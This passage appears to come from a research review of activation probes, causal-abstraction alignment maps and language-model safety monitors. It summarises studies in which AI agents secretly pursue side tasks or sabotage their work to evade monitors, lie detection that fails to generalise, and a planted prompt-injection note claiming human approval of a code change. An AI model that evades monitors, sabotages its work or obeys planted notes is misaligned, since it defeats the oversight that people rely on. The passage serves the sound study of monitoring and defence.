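The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Only countably many activation vectors can occur in a layer, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can give each vector its own code number in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the input, so the coordinate assigned to a variable determines that variable's value, whatever the variable is.

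After a swap, the variable's coordinate holds the source's code and the spare coordinate still holds the base's. This combination doesn't occur in ordinary runs, so the inverse map can send it to any unused activation vector. The two codes together determine what the algorithm would output. By the third assumption, some activation vector and all vectors close enough to it make the network produce that output. There are uncountably many such vectors, so at least one is always unused, and the inverse map sends the combination there.

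Such a map amounts to a look-up table with an entry for each way to combine one sentence's code with another's. With 100 sentences and one variable, that makes 9,900 entries. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. Their theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training would find it or that a trained map would work on new sentences.

### Maps of different strength on trained and random networks

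To see what training finds, they used the task with two pairs. Each object was a list of four numbers. The networks had three layers of 16 neurons and were over 99 per cent accurate. They compared three kinds of map. The identity map swaps neurons directly, the linear map rotates the activations first, and the non-linear map is an invertible neural network.

The identity map generally did worst. With the linear map, accuracy for the algorithm that checks both pairs was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would suggest that the network keeps these variables mainly in its early layers. With the non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. An overseer trying to locate the variables would therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the map used.

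They then applied the non-linear map to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. The best of five runs with the most complex map was over 80 per cent accurate.

One algorithm copies the first object into its variable and does everything else in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every map. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the non-linear map on 1.28 million swaps, its accuracy on those same swaps never exceeded 55 per cent. When they trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it got more than 99 per cent of them right. The map had enough capacity to memorise 1,000 swaps, but not the full table that the theorem describes.

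No two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activations, so the information was still present. But the network had pushed together the inputs it treats alike. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same matching pairs were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different matching pairs. Before any processing, these distances were 0.085 and 0.16. A map of limited capacity can easily miss differences that the network has shrunk this much.

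The language-model experiments used Pythia, a family of models whose developers also released versions saved during training. Only the two larger models tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned to name the recipient. A non-linear map still aligned the algorithm with the models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task, and it scored perfectly on all four sizes with random weights. The fully trained small models scored somewhat lower than their random versions, perhaps because their activations bunched together late in training and became harder to decode.

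The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it doesn't cover these failures. A network that gives wrong answers in ordinary runs can't implement an algorithm that gives right ones, so a perfect score here is a false positive. Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't detect this because it counts only runs with a swap. An overseer can catch such cases by also checking the network's accuracy in ordinary runs, but that check doesn't help when the network solves the task by a method other than the one proposed.

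### What the required complexity shows

The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at about training step 3,000. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained maps on versions from before and after that point.

| Alignment map | Accuracy as the model trains |
|---|---|
| Linear | Follows the model's own accuracy, and is close to perfect only at the end |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
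| Non-linear, 4 layers | Nearly perfect, apart from a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including with random weights |

The eight-layer map scored just as high before training, so its score is no evidence that the trained model uses the algorithm. The linear map's score is better evidence because it rose during training. Simpler maps suffice as training proceeds, so the complexity required of a map is more informative than its accuracy. The same idea led researchers to measure the description length of probes.

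The trend shows that training made a simple map sufficient, but it doesn't establish which algorithm the model learned. A model that had learned to name recipients in some other way might also make the order of the names easier to read and change. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suspect from the linear map's behaviour that the model encodes the variable linearly, but say they can't justify this intuition formally. They also found that the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

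Generalisation is another possible test. The maps worked on new test sentences, but in a further experiment accuracy was low when Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained on one set of names and tested on another. The pattern ABAB doesn't depend on the names, so a map that had isolated it should have kept working. The failure suggests that the map had learned something about the particular names. Sutter, Minder and colleagues conclude that transfer beyond the training data should be central to such analyses, though they don't know why their maps generalised as far as they did.

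### Does every network implement every algorithm?

The theorem revives an argument made by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. They argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation, which would make it pointless to say that a brain implements one. Other philosophers responded by requiring the object's parts to have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Causal abstraction is a precise version of that requirement, and the theorem shows that the problem remains if any map is allowed.

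Geiger, Harding and Icard, who helped develop the theory of causal abstraction, accept the result. In their view, a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some map matches to it. The map gives a researcher control over the network, since each setting of the algorithm's variables corresponds to a change in the network that has the predicted effect. They argue that this would be enough if the aim were only to explain one fixed list of inputs and outputs.

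They say a claim of this kind can be true without being a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, and the explanation is that the child checks each pair and compares the results. This explanation predicts that the child will also succeed with arrows that point up or down, whereas a look-up table for the original pictures predicts nothing about arrows. An algorithm is more likely to support predictions about new cases if the network encodes the algorithm's variables in a form that later layers readily use.

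This view gives some support to linear maps, because later layers can easily read a weighted sum. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency. But they don't claim that linear maps are always right, and they expect the appropriate restriction to vary with the kind of system and task.

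Their reply answers the philosophical charge better than the practical one. They point out that Sutter, Minder and colleagues had great difficulty finding the maps they had proved to exist. This was true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but training readily found perfect maps for random language models. An overseer who uses a flexible map can easily get a false positive, and can expose it only by testing the map on suitably different inputs.

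### Linear maps can also link unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the danger. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two so that the subject's gender appears to control the verb's number.

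For example, suppose the neuron is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the value along the verb direction is negative for "is" and positive for "are". The map's two coordinates are gender and the sum of gender and verb number. The swap copies only the sum.

| Run | Gender | Verb number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| "The woman next to the counter" | +1 | −1 | 0 |
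| "The man…" with the woman's sum | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The inverse map has to set the verb number to +1 to get a sum of 0 with gender still at −1, so the model writes "are". The reverse swap gives a verb number of −3, so the model keeps "is". The results look as if the model used a plural verb after "woman", although it never does in an ordinary run. With a pure rotation that mixes the two directions equally, the first swap would raise the verb number only to 0, the boundary between "is" and "are".

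Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs, another direction controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart relative to their spread. They also prove a version for rotations under stricter conditions. Parasite features don't require an inert neuron, because real models contain many directions that separate inputs.

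The experiment on Pythia-1B, an ordinary model without the extra neuron, used a trained map that rotates the activations and then applies a further linear map to just two coordinates. Swapping one of those two coordinates made the subject's gender strongly influence the verb's number in layers throughout the model. Rotation alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

It is implausible that a competent model chooses between "is" and "are" by gender. The same method is more likely to mislead when the proposed variable is plausible, as in the addition experiment. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, and a published benchmark suggests that it may use a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which needs a carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had not managed this with rotations, but the slightly stronger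 map did it well.

The researchers then moved activations to points throughout the map's two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving along it didn't change the answer, while moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. For a genuine variable, the direction that separates its values should largely coincide with the direction that changes the answer. The two did so when the researchers trained a map for ordinary subject-verb agreement, where plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs.

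Removing both dimensions from the model reduced its accuracy on sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1 on average. This is good but not conclusive evidence that addition doesn't depend on the two dimensions, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which is harder to explain away because no correct method of addition would do that. They acknowledge that the model may still represent the carry somewhere in a non-linear form.

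### Testing the tests

Measures meant to separate valid explanations from invalid ones should themselves be tested on systems whose workings are known. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built ten such systems, each with a high-level explanation that experts agree on. They made broken versions of each by altering either the system or the explanation, then tested whether more than thirty measures could distinguish the valid explanations from the broken ones.

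Measures that compare only outputs were unreliable, as were measures of whether the explanation's variables can be decoded from the system's internal states, such as probing accuracy. Only measures based on interventions worked reliably, and only if the interventions also covered parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If an explanation treats those parts as irrelevant, changing them should make no difference.

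Interchange intervention accuracy has a gap here, because it checks only the final output. An explanation can therefore score perfectly while its intermediate variables take the wrong values. Méloux and colleagues propose a measure that they call the causal abstraction error. It sets a variable in the explanation, makes a matching change in the system, runs both, and measures how far apart the results are:

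error = D(explanation's result, system's result translated into the explanation's variables).

D measures distance, and the final score combines the errors from many randomly chosen interventions, including some on the omitted parts. The score passed every test on all ten systems, and as few as 30 interventions could give a stable estimate.

This strongly supports intervening over decoding, but it does not resolve how to choose the map between a system and its explanation. Méloux and colleagues wrote each map by hand and assigned each part of the system to at most one variable. An overseer of a language model usually has to learn the map from data, and a learned map can mix every neuron in a layer.

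### Why capacity matters again

An intervention shows that a specific change to the activations produces a specific change in the output, which no probe can show. This holds however the researcher found the change, and it is enough for someone who only wants to steer the model. The further claim that the network uses a particular variable is weaker the more the alignment map could have contributed to the result.

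The map can contribute more to the result than a probe can, because it writes to the activations as well as reading them, and so can use one property it reads to set another. The earlier dispute over how powerful a probe should be therefore applies to maps too, and is harder to resolve. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend a linear map when there is independent reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity.

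Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model represents that a hint swayed its answer and uses this to decide whether to mention the hint. One direction in the activations might separate swayed answers from unswayed ones, while an unrelated direction makes the model mention hints. A linear map could combine the two, and the swaps would then wrongly suggest that the model knowingly conceals the hint's influence. To guard against this, the overseer could check whether moving along the first direction alone changes what the model mentions. The overseer could also train the same map on a copy of the model with random weights, and test it on kinds of hint that were not in its training data.

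## Experiments with language-model monitors of different strength

In practice, an overseer who only wants an alarm needs to know how much a monitor improves with more capacity, more computation or more to read.

### Probes borrow the monitored model's computation

Checking every prompt with a second language model is expensive. For example, screening prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25 per cent to the cost of running Sonnet. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic looked for cheaper ways to recognise prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. They trained monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless. The test prompts included about 2,500 that had drawn harmful answers from a model in earlier trials.

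Some monitors reused the activations of the largest model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family. Others were separate classifiers that took 0.6, 2, 9 or 25 per cent as much compute to run as that model. The score was AUROC computed only over false-alarm rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, because a monitor that flags many harmless prompts is useless in practice.

| Monitor that reuses the large model | Added cost (% of the large model) | Performance |
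|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1 | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Linear probe with a running average | 0.1 | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Linear probe after an added question about harm | 3 | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Large model with its final layer retrained | 4.25 | Slightly above the 25% classifier |

These compute figures are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the large model's architecture confidential. Retraining up to 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement.

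The two cheapest probes differ only in how they combine tokens when they judge a prompt. If the probe gives token t a score s_t, the running average is

m_t = ½ s_t + ½ m_(t−1),

and the final score is the highest value it reaches. Four dangerous-looking tokens in a row, each with a score of 1, raise it from 0 to 0.94 however long the prompt is. They would hardly move the average of a thousand tokens.

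A linear probe with a few thousand weights can match a far larger classifier because the probe performs only the last step of the computation. The monitored model does the rest, and it has to run anyway to answer the user. The probe's size is therefore a poor measure of how powerful the monitor is.

In a larger study, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) examined how much the size of the borrowed model matters. They trained probes on 20 models, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. They built six datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair consists of a true statement that a man served in the US Army and a false statement that he served in the Marine Corps.

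They measured error as 1 − AUROC. On true and false statements, with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 for the largest (72 billion). For a model with N billion parameters, a good fit is

E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22),

so doubling the model's size cuts the error by about 14 per cent. In the other four model families, the cut ranged from 7 to 24 per cent. A likely reason is that larger models know more facts, which no probe could supply itself.

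Larger models also need fewer labels. For D labels, Wu and Wei fit the error as

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N).

The error starts at 0.5 and falls towards E(N). For a 7-billion-parameter model and 10,000 labels, the formula gives 0.14. Ten times as many labels would lower the error to 0.10, and moving to the 72-billion-parameter model with the original 10,000 labels would lower it to 0.08. The comparison is rough, since the formula is typically off by 0.03.

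### More expressive probes need suitable training data

Wu and Wei also compared two probes. The smaller one reads the last token at one layer and has 3,584 weights on a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger one reads every token at every layer and has 100,352 weights. On Qwen2.5-32B, the smaller probe was more accurate with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the larger probe was more accurate above that number. Fits to smaller models predicted that with a million labels, the error would be 0.077 for the smaller probe and 0.065 for the larger one. The larger probe also reads more activations, which may account for part of this modest advantage.

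Extra capacity may not help a monitor at all when its training examples differ from the cases it will meet. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes to detect lies by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four other kinds of lie. These were false claims about the model that it had been told to make a user believe, denials that it knew the user's gender, wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context, and denials that it had dangerous knowledge.

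They compared logistic regression, the standard linear probe, with more structured alternatives. A quadratic probe also uses products of pairs of activations, so it can compute an exclusive-or. Another probe first reduces the activations to two directions, meant to separate whether a sentence is true from whether it contains a negation. The AUROCs below are for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

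| Probe | Persuading the user | Hiding the user's gender | Wrong answers | Denying knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Two directions | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Linear, trained on the same kind of lie | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Averaged over this layer and an earlier one, the quadratic probe scored 0.42, logistic regression 0.47 and the probe with two directions 0.48, all worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe gave the honest answer the higher lie score in 87 per cent of pairs. It separated the two groups well but had learned the wrong sign for this kind of lie. A more flexible probe can make this mistake just as easily.

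The probe in the last row is also linear, so linearity alone does not explain why the others failed. It had two advantages over them. It was trained on half of the dataset it was tested on, so it could pick up cues specific to that dataset, and it read the activations after a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive.

### Asking a question before reading the activations

Asking a question takes extra computation, because the model has to process the text again. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested whether the extra computation is worthwhile on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, to detect the model's own wrong answers to factual questions, and to tell positive from negative film reviews.

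The simplest monitor was a linear probe on the last token of the passage. For "prompted probing", the researchers added a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and put the probe on the last token before the model's answer. They also tried comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No", without a probe.

A further method spends its extra computation in advance, on a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

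h ≈ Σ zᵢ dᵢ.

The autoencoder's dictionary held about half a million directions dᵢ, and training allowed at most 64 of the coefficients zᵢ to be nonzero for any token. Researchers call these coefficients features and hope that each stands for a recognisable concept. Tillman and Mossing took each feature's highest value in the passage and gave a linear probe the values for the 1,000 most useful features. The autoencoder needed no labels, but it needed the activations for more than 140 billion tokens of text.

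Prompted probing was generally best when labels were scarce. With plenty of labels, the sparse features did about as well, and even the plain probe could beat the model's own yes-or-no answers. Probes had the largest advantage on wrong factual answers. Combining the question with the sparse features added little. Moustafa and colleagues found that sparse features performed much like ordinary activations on lies.

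The question contains no information about the passage, but Tillman and Mossing suggest that it causes the model to gather relevant information at the last token, where the linear probe can use it. If so, the extra pass helps the probe in the same way that computing the product ab did in the exclusive-or example.

Adding between 1 and 32 labelled examples to the prompt did not improve the model's answers, and on harassment and violence, more examples tended to make them worse. The comparison probably underrates prompting, because the researchers made little effort to improve the question and did not let the model reason before it answered. They also mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned on a larger set of moderation data, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

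### Using a probe to decide when to run a larger monitor

An overseer can save computation by running a probe on every case and a language model only on the cases the probe flags. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proposes using probes this way to find conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes were trained on synthetic conversations and reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on real ones. They did about as well as prompted or fine-tuned medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

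If the filter costs c₁ per case, the larger monitor costs c₂, and the filter passes on a fraction f of cases, the average cost is

c₁ + f·c₂.

If a filter uses 0.1 per cent as much compute as the larger monitor and passes 5 per cent of cases on to it, the two together use 5.1 per cent of the compute needed to run the larger monitor on every case. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe with a running average could cut compute more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance.

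The probe and the large monitor together sometimes did better than the large monitor alone. Suppose the large monitor on its own flags 90 per cent of harmful prompts and 1 per cent of harmless ones, and the probe sends it 99 per cent of harmful prompts and 5 per cent of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 89.1 per cent of harmful prompts, but its false-alarm rate is only 0.05 per cent. If the probe sent on every harmless prompt that the large monitor wrongly flags, the false-alarm rate would stay at 1 per cent.

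Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found the same effect with requests for help with cyber attacks. Their probe decides the clear cases, harmful or harmless, and leaves the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. The combined system had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error rate was lowest when Flash received about 8 per cent of prompts and rose when it received more, though the uncertainty in these estimates is large. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

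Anthropic's system for production use also starts with a probe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a version with two language models. The first model used a third as much computation per exchange as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. By the formula above, it accounted for (1/3) / (1/3 + 0.1), or 77 per cent, of the total computation. The final version uses a linear probe for the first step and combines a probe with a language model for the second. It uses an eighth as much computation as the version without probes and a fortieth as much as a single large classifier run on all traffic. On real traffic it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier system.

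Combining probes with separate classifiers works partly because they pick up different signals. The weakness of filtering is that cases the filter dismisses never reach the larger monitor.

### Stronger language models as monitors

Kramár and colleagues also used three Gemini models on their own as monitors. They measured a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash Lite, the smallest model, had an error of 3.71 per cent, Flash had 2.04 per cent, and Pro, the most capable, had 2.21 per cent. Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash but missed more attacks of every kind, so the two may differ mainly in how readily they call a request malicious. One of the probes had an error of 2.50 per cent in the main results, lower only than Flash Lite's, although Kramár and colleagues write that it beat all the language models.

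METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, removed this difference in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by giving each monitor its own threshold. AI agents carried out a software task while secretly doing a second task. A monitor read the transcript and estimated the probability that something was wrong. METR set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 5 per cent of runs without a secret task.

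METR ranks models by time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Monitors with longer horizons caught more side tasks, and agents with longer horizons completed more of them undetected. When the monitors could not see the agents' private reasoning, the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's was a good predictor of how often the agent succeeded undetected.

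The weakest monitors, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes missed the side task. Others noticed it but treated it as legitimate. For instance, GPT-4o detected that an agent had run a program that searches for security holes, but concluded that this might be part of the assigned work. Misjudging a transcript that was read correctly resembles the elicitation error in the theory of weak monitors. METR calls these results preliminary because the experiments used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and nobody had trained the agents to hide what they did.

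Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well oversight works when the overseer is much weaker than the system it oversees. They measured general ability in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players, on which a 400-point deficit means an expected score of about 9 per cent. They fitted curves relating general ability to performance in four games between an overseer and the system. They then used these curves to calculate the best results of a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one that then becomes trusted itself.

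For a total gap of 400 points, the chain succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate game, 13.5 per cent in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in a game about finding backdoors in code, and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. Debate's much higher rate suggests that the form of oversight can matter as much as the gap, though the figures depend on the fitted curves and each game's rules.

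### When reading more makes a monitor worse

More information often helps. METR found that showing monitors GPT-5's private reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52 to 80 per cent, among runs where the agent completed its side task. The report's summary gives the gain as over 50 points, with no explanation for the difference. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and the monitors usually caught its side tasks even without them.

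Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported a similar benefit from a classifier that reads a model's answer together with the prompt, instead of judging the two separately. People trying to break the safeguards found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. With so few weaknesses, chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable to the new design about a quarter of the time.

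Extra text can do harm, for example in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues hid cyber-attack requests in very long prompts filled with code. They also tested ordinary requests padded the same way, to more than 900,000 tokens on average.

| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts (%) | False alarms on ordinary long prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.7 | 13.6 |
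| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Attention within windows of ten tokens, trained on short prompts | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 |

When token scores are simply averaged, the low scores of harmless code can hide the attack. Taking the highest score avoids this, but then any single token can raise a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59 per cent of the time.

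An attention probe learns which tokens to weigh heavily. This kind of probe missed 88 per cent of the attacks before it was trained on long prompts and 1 per cent afterwards, so it had enough capacity all along. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, though, and the probe with short windows did nearly as well without it.

The 2026 conference paper *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* tested language models as monitors of other language models in three settings where agents tried to sabotage their own work unnoticed. Monitors often did better when they saw less of an agent's reasoning and actions, which the paper calls the less-is-more effect. The paper proposes having one monitor extract the relevant passages and another score only those. With GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor, this method detected sabotage in a set of programming tasks at a rate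 16.8 percentage points higher than the next-best method. In other tests it did about as well as the alternatives or better, and the filtering helped more when monitors had to score longer reasoning.

The guarantee that more information never hurts covers only the ideal monitor of Anwar, Bakker and colleagues and, given optional ignorance, the best predictor in a limited family. For an actual monitor,

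change in accuracy = (rise in the best achievable accuracy) − (rise in the monitor's shortfall from it).

A longer transcript can't lower the best achievable accuracy, but it can increase the monitor's shortfall by more than it raises that accuracy. If the best achievable accuracy rises by 5 points and the shortfall by 12, the monitor's accuracy falls by 7 points.

The probes in the table fall short in different ways. A probe that averages all tokens cannot ignore any of them, so it lacks optional ignorance. An attention probe can ignore irrelevant tokens, but after training on short prompts it did not do so reliably in long ones. A language model instructed to look for sabotage could in principle also ignore the irrelevant parts of a transcript, but the instruction does not guarantee that it will.

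Extracting passages can increase the usable information for the second monitor, as decrypting a message does, even if it discards some Shannon information. Extraction also adds a round of computation by the first monitor, so the improvement does not come only from the second monitor reading less.

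## Experiments comparing activations with text

An activation monitor may score well only because the activations preserve clues that are obvious in the transcript. An observer with the transcript, the weights and unlimited computation gains nothing from the activations, so experiments can only measure what activations add for particular, limited monitors. The result depends on whether the comparison monitor receives the text, a fresh run of the same model, another model's activations, or the probabilities behind the model's answer.

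### Replaying the conversation in a new context

Oldfield and colleagues tested whether a monitor benefits from reading the very computation that produced an answer. Their monitor adds small changes to the model's own weight matrices. A matrix W that would normally turn a vector h into Wh now gives

h′ = (W + m·b·aᵀ)h,

where training sets the vectors a and b. The switch m is 0 during the conversation and 1 afterwards, when the researchers ask whether the answer would have changed without the hint. The monitor can use everything the model stored during the conversation but can't alter it.

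To test whether activation monitors can detect something absent from the text, the researchers added a random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations in some runs and subtracted it in others. The monitors learned to tell the two kinds of run apart, although the transcript contained no clue to the difference.

Besides the stories with hints, the experiments included a task that simulates an attack on a coding agent. A model retrieved a proposed code change and had to accept or reject it. The retrieved data contained a planted note with a claim that a human had approved the change and an instruction to accept it. For each acceptance, the monitor had to predict whether the model would have rejected the change without the note.

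For each control, the researchers trained a new monitor on a different run of the same model, but kept the labels from the original run:

- **Paraphrase:** a small language model reworded the story.
- **Reformatting:** every word stayed the same, but the whole conversation went into a single user message, with tags to mark who wrote what.
- **Added system prompt:** the conversation stayed the same but followed a message explaining that it was a replay of an earlier run.

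They also tried a baseline that needs no training and uses only two probabilities from the original run:

score = ln p(other answer) − ln p(hinted answer).

A high score means the model only weakly preferred the hinted answer, so it might well have chosen the other one without the hint. The table gives the AUROC on the stories, averaged over five training runs.

| What the monitor uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
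|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reformatted run | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Run with added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased run | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer probabilities | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Model's own reply, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original run's advantage over the strongest control ranged from 0.004 for Gemma-4-12B to 0.014 for Qwen3-32B. For Gemma-4-12B, the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero. On the code changes, the original run scored 0.94 for Qwen3-14B and 0.80 for Gemma-4-12B, each about 0.01 above the strongest control. The larger models either accepted or rejected nearly all the changes, so the researchers couldn't use them for this task.

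Paraphrasing reduced monitoring performance more, partly because it changed what the model did. In about 17 per cent of Qwen3-14B's test cases, the hint swayed the model under only one of the two wordings. A monitor that judged the paraphrased run perfectly would be wrong about the original in all of these cases.

The narrow gap means that a replay is nearly as useful as the original run. An outside reader of the text might still do worse, because every control runs the same model on much the same story, hint and answer, so the model can repeat most of the relevant computation. To measure what activations add to text, the experiment would have needed a different language model trained on the same labels.

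The answer probabilities were a strong baseline on the stories, but their performance on the code changes varied by model. They scored only 0.56 for Qwen3-14B and 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B. The Gemma score was slightly above the trained monitor's, though the difference could be due to chance.

Every method did worse in the cases where paraphrasing changed whether the hint swayed the model, and the answer probabilities scored up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. Monitors of the original run still had the highest average score on these cases for all four models, often by a larger margin than usual. A plausible reason is that the model was nearly undecided without the hint, so small details of the wording determined the label. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know why the original computation helps.

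They also trained monitors on Qwen3-14B's runs without the hint to predict whether adding the hint would change the answer. The original run had an advantage here too, so this advantage can't come only from traces of the hint.

### Knowing an answer without expressing it

The probabilities behind an answer can also reveal a verdict that the answer doesn't express. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, use V-information to distinguish what a model knows from what it expresses. In their terms, a model knows a property to the degree that a linear probe can predict it from the activations, and expresses the property to the degree that someone can predict it from the answer. They estimate both with AUROC, so their results don't measure V-information in bits.

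Researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 sets of premises, each with a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions did, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning. The model answered "yes" every time, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A linear probe on layer 18 distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.964, tested only on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

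Counting the words that the conclusion shared with the premises scored 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder, a network that turns a passage into a vector, scored 0.642. Neither method is good at assessing logic, so outperforming them doesn't show that a good text monitor would fail. The model's own probabilities were a stronger baseline. The model always assigned "yes" a higher probability than "no", but the gap was usually smaller when the conclusion was invalid, and the gap alone scored 0.887. Requiring a larger gap before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent.

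In larger models, the probe's advantage over these probabilities nearly disappeared, at 0.010 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.008 for the 8-billion one. An overseer who can see output probabilities would therefore get nearly everything the probe finds.

Some of the probe's success also had nothing to do with logic. When the researchers removed the premises from the input, a probe still scored 0.817, even though it's impossible to judge whether a conclusion follows without seeing the premises. It was presumably detecting that some false conclusions sound odd. On conclusions that used the same words with the roles swapped, however, the probe scored only 0.592 without the premises, compared with 0.915 with them.

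### What another model's activations show

On the same trials, a probe on the activations of Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different company, reached an AUROC of 0.990. Villuri and colleagues write that they trained the probe on Qwen's structures and applied it to Phi's activations, and conclude that the computation is "model-general". But the two models' activation vectors have different lengths (1,024 and 3,072 numbers), so a probe trained on one model can't be applied to the other without a translation step, which the paper's main text doesn't describe. They may instead have trained a new probe on Phi's activations, in which case the result wouldn't show that the two models represent validity in the same way.

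On either reading, an overseer could get the verdict from another model at least as accurately as from Qwen, so the score of 0.964 is not evidence that the probe has found something only Qwen's internals contain. This is unsurprising, because an argument's validity depends only on its premises and conclusion.

The result is consistent with the weaker claim that Qwen computes the verdict itself. Linear probes scored at most 0.60 on its first few layers and about 0.95 on layer 16, so the layers in between must have made validity much easier to read linearly.

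Comparing models is more revealing when the property depends on the model, such as whether it will answer a question correctly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict this from a model's activations on the question alone. Probes trained on other models' activations generally predicted it about as well. But the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics questions, so evidence that one model would succeed was also good evidence that another would.

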